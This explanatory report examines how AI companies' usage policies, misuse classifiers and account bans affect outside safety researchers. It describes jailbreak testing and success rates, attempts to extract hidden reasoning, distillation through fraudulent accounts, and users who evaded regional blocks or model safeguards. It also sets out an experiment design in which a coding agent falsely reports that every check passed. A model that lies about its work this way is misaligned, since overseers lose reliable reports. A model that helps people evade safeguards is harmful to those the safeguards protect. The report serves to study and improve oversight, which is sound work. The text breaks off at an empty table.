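# How AI companies' abuse detection and account suspensions affect outside safety researchers

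## Why do outside safety researchers depend on accounts that a company can close?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their most capable AI models on their own computers and sell access to them. Every customer needs an account, which the company monitors. When activity appears to break the rules, the company may refuse a request, send a warning or close the account. It aims these measures at fraudsters, hackers and spies, but they can also affect people who test the models for dangerous flaws, because testers often have to send the same requests as people who want to exploit those flaws.

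An outside researcher here means someone who studies a company's model without working for that company as an employee or contractor. Much of the work is red teaming, which means testing a system as an attacker would to find its flaws. The term comes from computer security, where a red team has permission from the organisation it attacks, but in AI it also covers outsiders who may not have permission.

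A company's usage policy lists forbidden uses, and its terms of service are the contract that binds every account holder to that list. Violating the policy therefore breaches the contract, and the company can respond by closing the account or going to court.

### What an account gives access to

Customers use a company's model in three main ways. A chat product such as ChatGPT is a page or app where a person types messages. A programming interface, or API, lets a researcher's own software send thousands of requests and store the answers, and most measurement is done this way. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, lets the model write and run programs and work through a long task with little supervision.

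All three require an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which proposed protecting good-faith testers from lawsuits and suspensions, contrasts this with earlier technologies that researchers studied. Anyone can use a search engine without logging in, and many social media posts are public. A chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked, so the developer has more control over who can examine the system. Developers also often keep a model's design, size and training data secret, so outsiders have little to study except its answers.

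A researcher who loses an account loses access to the model under study. They cannot finish experiments in progress, repeat completed ones, or check whether the company has fixed the flaws those experiments exposed. The loss can also disrupt unrelated work, because the same account may provide the coding agent that writes the researcher's analysis scripts or sorts thousands of answers into categories.

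A researcher who loses an account can also lose money. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, prepaid credits expire after a year and are nonrefundable except where the law requires a refund, and OpenAI can suspend or terminate them when it cuts off the customer's use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals, apply the same no-refund rule to subscriptions. Where the law allows, they also limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the previous twelve months' payments, which may not cover a researcher's lost month of work.

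Researchers may also lose stored conversations when a company closes their accounts. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can still log in to export their data or delete their accounts, but the company may restrict what they can retrieve, depending on the violation. This precaution is sensible for most users, but a researcher who was collecting harmful answers in order to count them may be unable to retrieve the experiment's data.

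Account enforcement can also affect a researcher's colleagues. Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold for "unusual activity", and members whose own accounts are in good standing then lose access through the organisation until a review succeeds. Anthropic also bases its warnings to API customers on the amount of violating behaviour across the entire API account, so when a laboratory shares one account, a student's jailbreak tests count towards the same threshold as everyone else's work.

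### Three kinds of experiment

Adversarial experiments measure how well a model's safeguards resist attack. The usual tool is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A researcher might take 200 requests that a model normally refuses, rework each one with the same jailbreak and send them all. The share the model now answers is the jailbreak's success rate, and it is hard to judge a defence without one.

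Companies attack their own models to test their safeguards. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish press report, describes an internal OpenAI test in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, the steps it works through before answering. By OpenAI's own figures, one type of attack succeeded 54% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI presented in November 2026. Outsiders have used the same general method to find weaknesses in released products. Longpre and colleagues list failures in languages with little training text, attacks that work by ordinary persuasion, and ways to remove safeguards by training a model further through the company's own interface.

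Dangerous-domain experiments measure what a model knows or can do in fields where the knowledge could cause mass harm, so that researchers can learn how much help a malicious user could get from it. For example, a researcher might give the model a hundred questions about handling viruses and compare its score with that of trained biologists. To test hacking, the researcher might ask the model to find the weak point in a practice network.

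This measurement has become more important and harder to make from outside. Anthropic states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of Claude, that tests of its 2025 models clearly showed they were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It can no longer give that assurance for current models, so it has put stronger safeguards on recent ones. These block a wide range of biological research questions, including many that would belong in any serious exam.

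Misalignment experiments test whether a model deceives, sabotages or pursues aims that its users did not set. For example, a researcher might ask a coding agent to repair a program, set up one check so that it cannot pass, and then compare the agent's closing report with the log of what it did. If the agent reports that every check passed, it has lied about its work. In some experiments, researchers instruct or train a model to deceive, to test whether a monitoring method would detect the deception. The record of such an experiment contains a user telling an AI system to mislead people.

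The categories overlap. Someone who tests whether a jailbreak can extract facts about pathogens is running an adversarial and a dangerous-domain experiment at once.

### From refusal to ban

A company's possible responses form a rough ladder:

1. Refusal. The model, or a filter placed around it, declines a single request and the account stays as it was.
2. Restriction. The user keeps the account but loses some of what it could do. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists limits on access to its products and blocks on sharing particular content.
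3. Warning. The company tells the user that it has seen a likely violation. In OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* the company calls this "a notice, not an immediate suspension" and adds that continued violations may lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation.
4. Suspension. The user loses access to the account for a time.
5. Ban. The user loses access, and the company means the loss to be permanent.

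Any measure beyond refusing a single request is account-level enforcement, since it affects the account. Refusals also matter to researchers because researchers often measure them. Longpre and colleagues point out that an outsider can have trouble telling whether a separate filter caught the question, the model itself declined, or the chat window cut off an answer already under way.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to try each lesser penalty before closing an account. When choosing a penalty, OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. Its contract with individual users lets it suspend or terminate access for a breach of its rules, to comply with the law, or where use of the service "could cause risk or harm" to the company, its users or anyone else. The last ground applies even if the user has broken no rule. Anthropic's listed reasons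 for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms and creating an account from a country it does not serve.

Companies do not always distinguish between a suspension and a permanent ban in their wording. Anthropic, for example, invites users to appeal if it has "wrongly suspended or terminated" an account, then tells them to log in with their "banned" account. A researcher who reports a "suspension" may therefore be describing a ban that the company meant to be permanent.

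A ban can also extend beyond the account that caused it. In its cases on weapons development, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people involved. One case involved a small Russia-based team that was writing software for attack drones. Eight of the team's nine accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. Few would object in that instance, but it shows that an account can be banned because of its link to another account.

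### Why companies enforce

Companies keep the power to close accounts mainly because people use these systems to cause serious harm. Anthropic describes a group of criminals, suspected affiliates of the data-theft gang ShinyHunters, who broke into companies and demanded payment not to publish the data they stole. In about 34 hours, one affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which gave access to the systems of over 40 organisations, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. A company that could stop this and did nothing would deserve serious blame.

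Companies also protect their products against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A rival can use it to copy a model cheaply. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week over attempts to copy its models. OpenAI also cites a safety risk, since a copy may keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards.

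Companies also ban accounts for reasons that have little to do with what anyone typed, such as use from certain countries, which makes the headline totals hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* puts the number of accounts it banned between January and June 2026 at 11.4 million, compared with Anthropic's figure of 1.45 million for the previous six months. The total combines misuse with breaches of the terms and of the regional restrictions, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. Companies publish far fewer cases of malicious use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts just over 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out how many of its banned accounts belonged to attackers, to ordinary customers in the wrong country or to researchers.

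The threat reports also call for some caution because the companies investigate, choose and write up the cases themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that it selects the most notable activity, not typical misuse. The reports are therefore good evidence that serious abuse happens but poor evidence of how common it is.

### Requests without intentions

A company can see a user's request but can only infer its purpose. This is especially hard in biology, where much of the science is dual use, meaning that the same result can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes five cases in which it banned users over biological work, even though it says they were working scientists and does "not assert that they intended harm". One had been planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, research that might help to detect a coming pandemic but might also help to start one. The bans may not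 have been for subject matter alone, because Anthropic also found that the users had evaded its regional restrictions and tried to obscure the purpose of their research.

A company learns little by asking users to explain themselves. One person in the same report posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector while drafting weapons documents that Anthropic believes were for the Chinese navy. An intruder boasted that two of the companies he had broken into and extorted had paid him $2,000 and $5,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. If the boast was true, he had been both a security researcher and a criminal towards the same companies. Anthropic thinks users who openly state malicious aims are often amateurs, since capable actors make their work look respectable. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it is hard on honest researchers, whose legitimate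 work also looks respectable.

Researchers argue that wrongly closing an account harms its owner immediately, and harms the public later if a flaw goes unreported. Longpre and colleagues also suspect, from the history of social media platforms, that a company may limit outside research to avoid bad headlines and lawsuits. They present this as a danger to guard against, not as a finding about any particular ban.

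### Models that nobody can switch off

Some developers publish their models for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy that no company can withdraw. Anthropic's report describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the engineering help. The ban did not affect the finished system, because it ran on local models on the operator's premises.

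The permanence of a downloaded model also helps safety researchers. Another team can repeat an experiment exactly, whereas a company may alter or retire a model that it hosts. Researchers can also look inside a downloaded model. Longpre and colleagues note that rigorous testing often requires internal quantities, such as the scores a model gives to each possible next word, and access to the version from before safety training. Companies seldom offer either for their closed models. Experiments that train a model to deceive are also much easier on a copy that the researcher controls.

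Researchers cannot test the systems that most people use by downloading a model. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million weekly users when Longpre and colleagues wrote, and they observe that researchers prefer to test widely used products because a flaw there poses an immediate risk. A hosted product also includes filters, monitoring and a chat interface, which exist only on the company's side. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded model may not work on ChatGPT, and researchers need an account to find out. Even a researcher who studies only downloadable models may rely on a company's coding agent to run the experiments.

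## Do the companies' rules allow outsiders to test their models for safety?

The companies' rules mostly do not allow outsiders to test models for safety unless the company has agreed to the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which rules out jailbreak tests. All three can make exceptions, but outside researchers are not entitled to one.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, apply across its products. Its Terms of Use add rules for individual customers, and separate business terms govern the API. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version effective from 12 November 2026, binds everyone who uses Claude, including through a cloud provider or reseller. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, covers the Google products that refer to it.

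| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and bypassing safeguards | Forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards | Forbids jailbreaks without its prior authorisation | Forbids circumventing safety filters |
| Reverse engineering and hidden reasoning | Forbids reverse engineering, and extracting hidden reasoning by circumvention | No specific rule in the usage policy | No specific rule in the usage policy |
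| Training models on outputs | Forbids it for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Forbids it for any AI model without prior authorisation | No specific rule in the usage policy |
| Weapons and hacking | Forbids weapons development and breaching others' systems | Forbids weapons design and unauthorised hacking; allows authorised security testing | Forbids content that facilitates violent extremism, illegal acts or malware |
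| Exceptions | OpenAI decides case by case, for specific partners | Anthropic authorises in advance | Google may make them on scientific or public-benefit grounds, among others |
| Penalties | Loss of access or other penalties; OpenAI may give notice and reasons | Warning, limits, suspension or termination, on suspicion | Notice after a confirmed violation; repeated violations may bring restrictions |

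### What counts as a forbidden test

OpenAI's ban is the broadest. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" but does not define the phrase. On a plain reading, it covers any safety test that OpenAI did not ask for, however harmless. That would include the coding-agent experiment with the check that cannot pass, even though the researcher uses no jailbreak and requests nothing dangerous.

The same policy allows customers to use the models for research and "model evaluation and benchmarking", within "these boundaries". The permission is in a passage about training rival models, so the boundaries could be the limits on training or the whole policy. Either way, OpenAI does not explain where evaluation ends and safety testing begins. A researcher who scores a model on maths problems is clearly evaluating it, but one who counts how often it lies could be evaluating it or testing its safety.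 The ban is probably not new, since OpenAI's changelog for the October 2026 revision lists no change to the rules on safety testing.

Anthropic's rule is narrower. It forbids users to intentionally bypass the company's guardrails without authorisation, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Its examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model will read. A researcher who reworks 200 refused requests with a jailbreak therefore needs permission. The coding-agent experiment seems to be allowed, although a researcher who instructs Claude to deceive a simulated user might be asking for a harmful output. Anthropic also holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems, so a researcher could be in breach if an agent acts outside its test environment.

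Anthropic gives some reassurance to people who measure refusals, saying that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Its newest rule, in the November policy, forbids "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, which could have covered experiments that threaten a model with deletion to see how it reacts. The Protos news article *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that Anthropic wrote that the rule does not apply to "model testing and research". Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm commentary, gives the same reading. But this exemption covers only the cruelty rule, and it appears in Anthropic's explanation of the policy rather than in the clause itself, where only the word "needless" protects researchers.

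Google doesn't ban safety testing as such, but it forbids generating or distributing content that facilitates "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters", and gives manipulating the model to contravene its policies as an example. The ban on distribution could affect researchers who publish papers containing jailbreak prompts that Google's model helped write.

### Weapons, hacking and training on outputs

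The weapons and hacking rules mostly forbid doing harm, not measuring what a model knows. OpenAI forbids breaching "another's" system, so researchers can let a model attack their own practice network without breaking that rule, though the exercise may still be an unsolicited safety test. Anthropic expressly allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, or that fall within an authorised bug bounty. That exemption helps people who use Claude to test other systems, but not people who attack Claude itself, who would need Anthropic's permission.

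Anthropic's weapons rules forbid modifying, designing or testing a biological agent to adjust its transmissibility, among other properties, with no matching exemption for defensive or academic work. A researcher who asks Claude a hundred exam questions about handling viruses is not designing anything, but asking it to plan an experiment that alters one of these properties, in order to grade the plan, comes much closer to what the rules forbid.

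Hidden reasoning is useful to researchers who study deception because it may show whether a model's false answer contradicts its own reasoning. OpenAI forbids attempts to extract it through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or bypassing safeguards. Its contract with individual customers also forbids extracting answers automatically, so a script that collects thousands of answers from a personal ChatGPT account breaks the contract even if every question is harmless.

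Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about using its models' answers to train other models. A researcher who wants to use Claude's answers to train a small program that detects deception needs Anthropic's authorisation, because its rule covers any AI model. OpenAI restricts only models intended as alternatives to its own products, so its rule would not cover a deception detector. But it does cover people who collect answers during an evaluation and later supply them for training a rival model, even if they train nothing themselves. Researchers who publish large sets of answers therefore have some reason to worry about how others will use them.

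### Who decides that a test is legitimate

OpenAI grants exceptions to "specific partners" after considering who they are, what they propose and what safeguards they have. Each approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. The policy's only example is national security and law enforcement work. Anthropic names two programmes where users can apply for adjusted safeguards, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. Judging by their names, neither suits research into whether Claude deceives its users.

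Google's wording is the most favorable to science. The company says it may make exceptions on "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic" grounds, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. Google announced this wording in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, presenting the update as a simplification that introduced no new policies and left enforcement unchanged. Google gives no further detail about when the exceptions apply, as the technology news site 9to5Google pointed out. The policy describes no way to obtain an exception in advance, so a researcher may learn whether a test qualifies only after Google has objected to it.

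In each case the company judges tests of its own product. Longpre and colleagues found the same arrangement in 2024 in Meta's and Anthropic's promises to security researchers. Both companies reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta could also revoke the right to use Llama 2, a model that people download. A researcher who lost that right may still have a working copy.

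There is a reasonable argument for letting companies decide who may test their models. Attackers pose as researchers, and they would claim any exemption that was open to everyone. A company can also compare a request with the rest of the account's activity, which an outside reviewer would not normally see. But companies also want to avoid bad headlines and lawsuits, which could bias their decisions.

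Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, changed its terms to add penalties, including suspension and legal action, for research into whether its images infringe copyright. The terms warned that if a user knowingly infringed someone's rights and it cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You". A company may fairly object to users who infringe copyright, but a researcher has to produce an infringing image to show that the system makes them.

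### Penalties and notice

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company act when it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy. In an earlier version, the condition was "if we learn that you have violated" it. This matters to researchers because their requests look suspicious even when they have permission or are breaking no rule. Anthropic also forbids banned users to return through another account and forbids others to give them access, so a banned researcher who finishes an experiment on a colleague's account puts the colleague in breach too.

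A test can also cause trouble for a business that took no part in it. Marks & Clerk warn that a company running a customer chatbot built on Claude may be at risk because of what its users do. If a red-teamer jailbreaks a shop's chatbot, the shop may lose its access to Claude.

OpenAI does not promise advance notice to users it believes have broken its rules, though it does promise notice before closing a free account that has been inactive for a year. OpenAI "may" send details and reasons after it acts on someone's content or activity.

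Google promises more on the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, where it says it will notify users in the product or by email once it has confirmed a violation. It also says repeated violations may lead to restrictions, though it does not rule out acting on a single one. The possible penalty is larger too, because Google may restrict the whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and documents.

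### What has changed since 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024. All seven companies published a list of forbidden uses, but only OpenAI and Anthropic described in any detail how they enforced it. Only Google and Inflection gave users some justification when they blocked a request, and neither explained why a particular prompt broke the rules. The researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

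Companies now disclose more about how they enforce their rules. Google describes a mix of automated detection and human review and gives restricted users a link to appeal. Anthropic has an appeal form for banned users, although its page on appeals does not promise an explanation of the ban. These changes help people contest penalties, but they do not expand the testing that the rules allow.

The 2024 comparison also recorded two companies that had moved towards allowing tests. In a single sentence, Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, permitted "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks, provided that users immediately reported any output that broke the rules and used it only to document the attack. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, Longpre and several co-authors noted that Cohere made no explicit legal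 promise.

In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules, to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues judged this the closest any of the seven companies had come to full legal protection, though they thought it unclear which activities the safe harbour covered.

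Neither phrase appears in OpenAI's usage policies of November 2026 or in its Terms of Use for individuals. An academic who relies on the 2024 promise therefore also faces a ban on safety tests that OpenAI did not request. The promise and the ban can both apply, because a company that has promised not to sue a researcher can still close the researcher's account.

### Forbidden but usually tolerated

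Many researchers have run forbidden tests anyway. Longpre and colleagues list more than a dozen published studies that broke models' safeguards, and note that the companies' terms prohibited much of this work. The researchers published under their own names, so the companies could easily have identified them. The papers are good evidence that the rules did not stop the research, but they do not show how many researchers kept their accounts.

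Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax", but they also knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Their evidence comes from their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who were too worried to try such research. It also dates from early 2024, so it is weak evidence of how strictly companies enforce their rules now.

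A researcher doesn't gain a right to continue testing because a company has tolerated it so far. OpenAI states in its Terms of Use that failing to enforce a provision "is not a waiver of our right to do so later", so it can still enforce its terms against someone who has run jailbreak tests on a ChatGPT account for a year without a warning.

Researchers cannot be sure what is allowed, even when nobody is being punished, because the written rule is stricter than the company's practice and the company does not publish its practice. If two people run the same test and only one loses an account, they cannot find the reason in the written rules. Neither can tell whether the company had a good reason, such as other activity on the account, or disliked what one of them published.

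Companies can also enforce their rules more strictly without changing them. OpenAI promises individual customers at least 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that materially harm them, but it doesn't promise notice before enforcing existing terms more strictly. A researcher can therefore lose an account during a study under a rule that OpenAI wasn't enforcing when the study began.

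## How does a monitoring system decide that an account is a problem?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish an outline of how a message can lead to a closed account. Software scores messages for signs of forbidden use and records the suspicious ones. When the records for one account add up, or something else about the account looks wrong, the company may warn the user, restrict the account or close it. The companies describe the scoring in some detail but say little about the final decision. Neither promises that a person will review every ban before it takes effect.

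Almost all the evidence comes from the companies' own help pages, developer guides, misuse reports, and documents published under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that makes online services account for how they moderate content. Outsiders can't inspect the systems to check how closely they match these descriptions.

### Scoring a message

The main tool is a misuse classifier, an automated system that scores requests and answers for signs of forbidden use. The company sets a threshold, and the system flags any message that scores above it. A flag records an apparent violation but does not yet carry a penalty. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent messages.

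Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), some work from written instructions and others have had extra training for the task. Several run at once during a user's conversation, each looking for one kind of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so they have to be accurate without using much computing power. OpenAI uses classifiers together with slower reasoning models, which work through a question in steps before answering. It doesn't explain which messages go to the reasoning models.

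Both companies also use hash matching, in which a program reduces a file to a short code and compares it with the codes of known files. Anthropic uses it to find known images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI also keeps blocklists but doesn't say what is on them, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes action against web addresses that lead to illegal content. These methods recognise only what someone has already catalogued, so they probably cause safety researchers little trouble. A classifier, by contrast, has to judge new text, and a jailbreak test can look just like an attack.

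A flag can change the responses a user gets well before it puts the account at risk of suspension. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malicious software, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer by adding instructions to its system prompt, the background text that sets how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may also temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove them after a period with few or no violations. The company acknowledges that its filters produce both false positives and false negatives.

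OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks on requests about biology or hacking, and if the check fails, the user gets no answer. A notice about such a check does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation, according to its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Another version of the page mentions "account-level checks", which OpenAI does not immediately remove when a user complains about a blocked answer.

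Measures short of suspension can spoil an experiment. Suppose a researcher sends 200 jailbreak prompts and the company tightens the filters after the fiftieth. The overall success rate is then an average over two sets of safeguards. Unless the researcher knows when the filters changed, they may attribute resistance to the model's training when it came from the filters.

### Adding up the flags

Someone can lose access at once for a serious enough violation, but both companies also count smaller ones. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a developer guide to the checks introduced with GPT-5, gives the clearest account of how the counting works. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk levels, its requests start returning errors and OpenAI sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's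 access to the model. The guide applies this mainly to suspicious biological and chemical activity. It gives no figure for "repeatedly", and OpenAI says the criteria may change.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate procedure for suspected hacking, which applies to models that OpenAI rates "High" or "Critical" on its own scale of dangerous cyber capability. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may revoke access temporarily, and it refers to a seven-day period after which access returns. It acknowledges that legitimate security research "may occasionally be flagged" because it is still calibrating the system.

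Both procedures depend on how precisely OpenAI can tell who sent a request. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models usually sends all its customers' messages through one account. OpenAI therefore recommends attaching a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stands for one end user, to each request. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, this reduces the chance that one person's misuse disrupts the whole organisation. If OpenAI detects suspicious hacking requests, it can cut off a single identified user, but without identifiers the whole organisation can lose access.

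A laboratory that gave each member a code might protect its other members in the same way, although OpenAI wrote the advice for companies with customers. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation involving biology or chemistry, it blocks the identifier from its models completely, and it says that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A student's code blocked by mistake would therefore stay blocked even after the mistake was found. In *API Safeguards Tools*, Anthropic describes similar codes as optional and says they let it pinpoint violations more precisely, but it does not promise to spare an organisation's other users.

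OpenAI also gives its business customers a record of some penalties. Its developer documentation describes a "safety case" that contains the date, a code for the user or other entity involved, a notice of a warning or deactivation, and a reason, which may be blank. A laboratory could therefore learn that OpenAI has cut someone off without learning which request led to it.

Counting harmful messages doesn't work if each message looks harmless. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find suppliers of goods with military uses and to write to them in ways that hid the buyers. Each supplier search and price request was routine. In another case, a China-based studio ran more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps. Its instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, so nobody could have detected the fraud from a single exchange.

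Anthropic looks for such patterns with hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of trouble across the account. Anthropic uses this method to monitor Claude's computer use and potentially harmful hacking. OpenAI's published outline contains no equivalent step. Summaries make it possible to review a long history, but they leave things out. If a researcher wrote only once, at the start, that the target was a practice network, a summary might mention the attack but omit that explanation.

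### A threshold in numbers

Neither company publishes how many flags lead to a warning or a ban, or how often its classifiers are wrong. The example below, in which every number is invented, shows why the choice of threshold matters so much.

A hypothetical company has 1,000,000 accounts. Malicious users run 100 of them, safety researchers run 200, and ordinary customers run the other 999,700. Each ordinary customer sends 300 messages a month, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, an average of 0.3 wrong flags per customer. If the errors fall at random, 74.1% of ordinary customers get no flag in a month, 22.2% get one, 3.3% get two, and 0.36% get three or more.

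Among 999,700 users, 0.36% is about 3,600 people. Suppose that 90 of the malicious users and 190 of the researchers also reach three flags. The table compares that threshold with one of 20 flags, which 80 malicious users and 190 researchers still reach.

| Invented example | All accounts | 3 flags or more | 20 flags or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Safety researchers | 200 | 190 | 190 |
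| Ordinary customers | 999,700 | about 3,600 | practically none |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 3,880 | 270 |
| Malicious share | 0.01% | 2.3% | 30% |

With a threshold of three flags, more than 97% of the accounts the company catches are not malicious, even though the classifier correctly labels 99.9% of ordinary messages. Ordinary customers outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate results in more wrongly caught accounts than there are attackers. Raising the threshold to 20 flags fixes this. The company then spares about 3,600 ordinary users and misses only ten more malicious ones.

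Raising the bar does not help the researchers. Ordinary customers are flagged by chance, which seldom happens 20 times in a month, but researchers are flagged because of what their experiments involve. A researcher who sends 200 jailbreak prompts gets 50 flags even if the classifier catches only a quarter of them. The higher bar therefore increases researchers' share of the accounts over it from 5% to 70%. A company that judged the change by the number of innocent accounts caught would see a 95% improvement, from about 3,790 to 190, but all 190 would belong to researchers.

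The result depends on some simplifications, such as treating wrong flags as random. In practice, some people's ordinary work keeps setting off the same classifier. Suppose 1,000 of the ordinary customers are toxicologists, crime novelists and the like, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their messages. They would average 15 flags a month each, and about 125 of them would reach 20. A high threshold therefore spares most ordinary customers but still catches some people with unusual jobs.

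The ratio of researchers to attackers is also a guess. If there were 10,000 malicious accounts instead of 100, and 8,000 of them passed the higher bar, researchers would make up only about 2% of the accounts caught, and the company's list would look very accurate. But 190 of the 200 researchers would still be on it, because having more attackers doesn't lower a researcher's flag count.

### Evidence other than the messages

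A company needs evidence beyond the messages themselves to tell apart people whose messages look alike. Non-content signals are facts about an account other than what the user writes, such as its location, payment details, linked accounts or volume of requests. Anthropic says it compares accounts with typical usage to find unusual spikes in activity, and checks its own records against outside information such as industry reports. It also watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where abusers might gather.

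OpenAI lists "abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns" as one reason for a warning, and shared accounts or API keys as a possible reason for closure. It may also restrict an account if someone else seems to have accessed it or the user hasn't completed a required identity or age check. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a digest of an OpenAI post, reports that the company may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

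Some of these signals could help a researcher, since a long-standing account under a real name at a known university is hard to confuse with a criminal's throwaway one. Others could count against the researcher, because a script that sends thousands of test questions in an afternoon produces a spike in activity, as an attack does.

### The biology cases

The best documented example of a company combining signals is a set of five biology cases that Anthropic described in September 2026. Anthropic banned working scientists in these cases without asserting that they meant harm, and its account shows how content, location, identity and institution were considered together.

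One investigation began in May 2026, when the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain, more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. Such work can help with vaccines. The classifier blocked every exchange about the proposal, so Claude gave no help with it. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. It found that the request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve.

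In a second case, the researcher planning the bird-flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. This person worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. The account connected from an unsupported region through rented servers in the United States, and its email address had an automatically generated username. Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly provided clerical help with planning, data analysis and writing.

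In the remaining cases, the classifiers did little or nothing. A grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, proposed to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes. Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour, and no classifier stopped it. The account looked much more suspicious than the application. Someone had created it from a random email address shortly before using it, its logins were traced to servers that a banned group of accounts had also used, and it turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

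The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can be designed as painkillers or poisons. In one of them, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic built its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so it largely let this work through, as intended. Anthropic said it banned these accounts for evading its regional restrictions.

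Anthropic could not establish what the scientists intended, and it didn't have to, because using Claude from an unsupported country breaks the rules whatever the purpose. The cases are therefore poor evidence of what would happen to a biologist who ran the same experiments from a supported country under their own name. They do show that a blocked request can still lead to an investigation, which matters for researchers who measure refusals, because their work deliberately produces blocked requests.

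Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't allow the good uses of biology and stop the bad ones. The company wants to rely more on evidence about accounts and institutions, and to retain enough data to spot misuse later. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, who called the matter "an incredibly nuanced situation" in a comment to The New York Times. The article also reports that Anthropic says it chose to be overly cautious in every case because of the possible consequences.

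Outsiders, including other biologists, cannot judge whether the bans were reasonable, because Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, countries and institutions, and the specific agents and techniques. It did so because identifying people could expose them to harm, which is fair to those who may be innocent. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that uncertainty about the scientists' aims was part of the reason.

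Bans also worked poorly against the people who had put the most effort into evasion. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case returned within days under new identities, and the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through other companies. Bans do keep out researchers who obey the rule against opening another account.

### Who makes the decision

Whether a person reviews a case before the penalty depends on the company and the kind of penalty. The published statements, spread across several documents, don't establish a general rule.

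| Decision | What the company says about human review |
|---|---|
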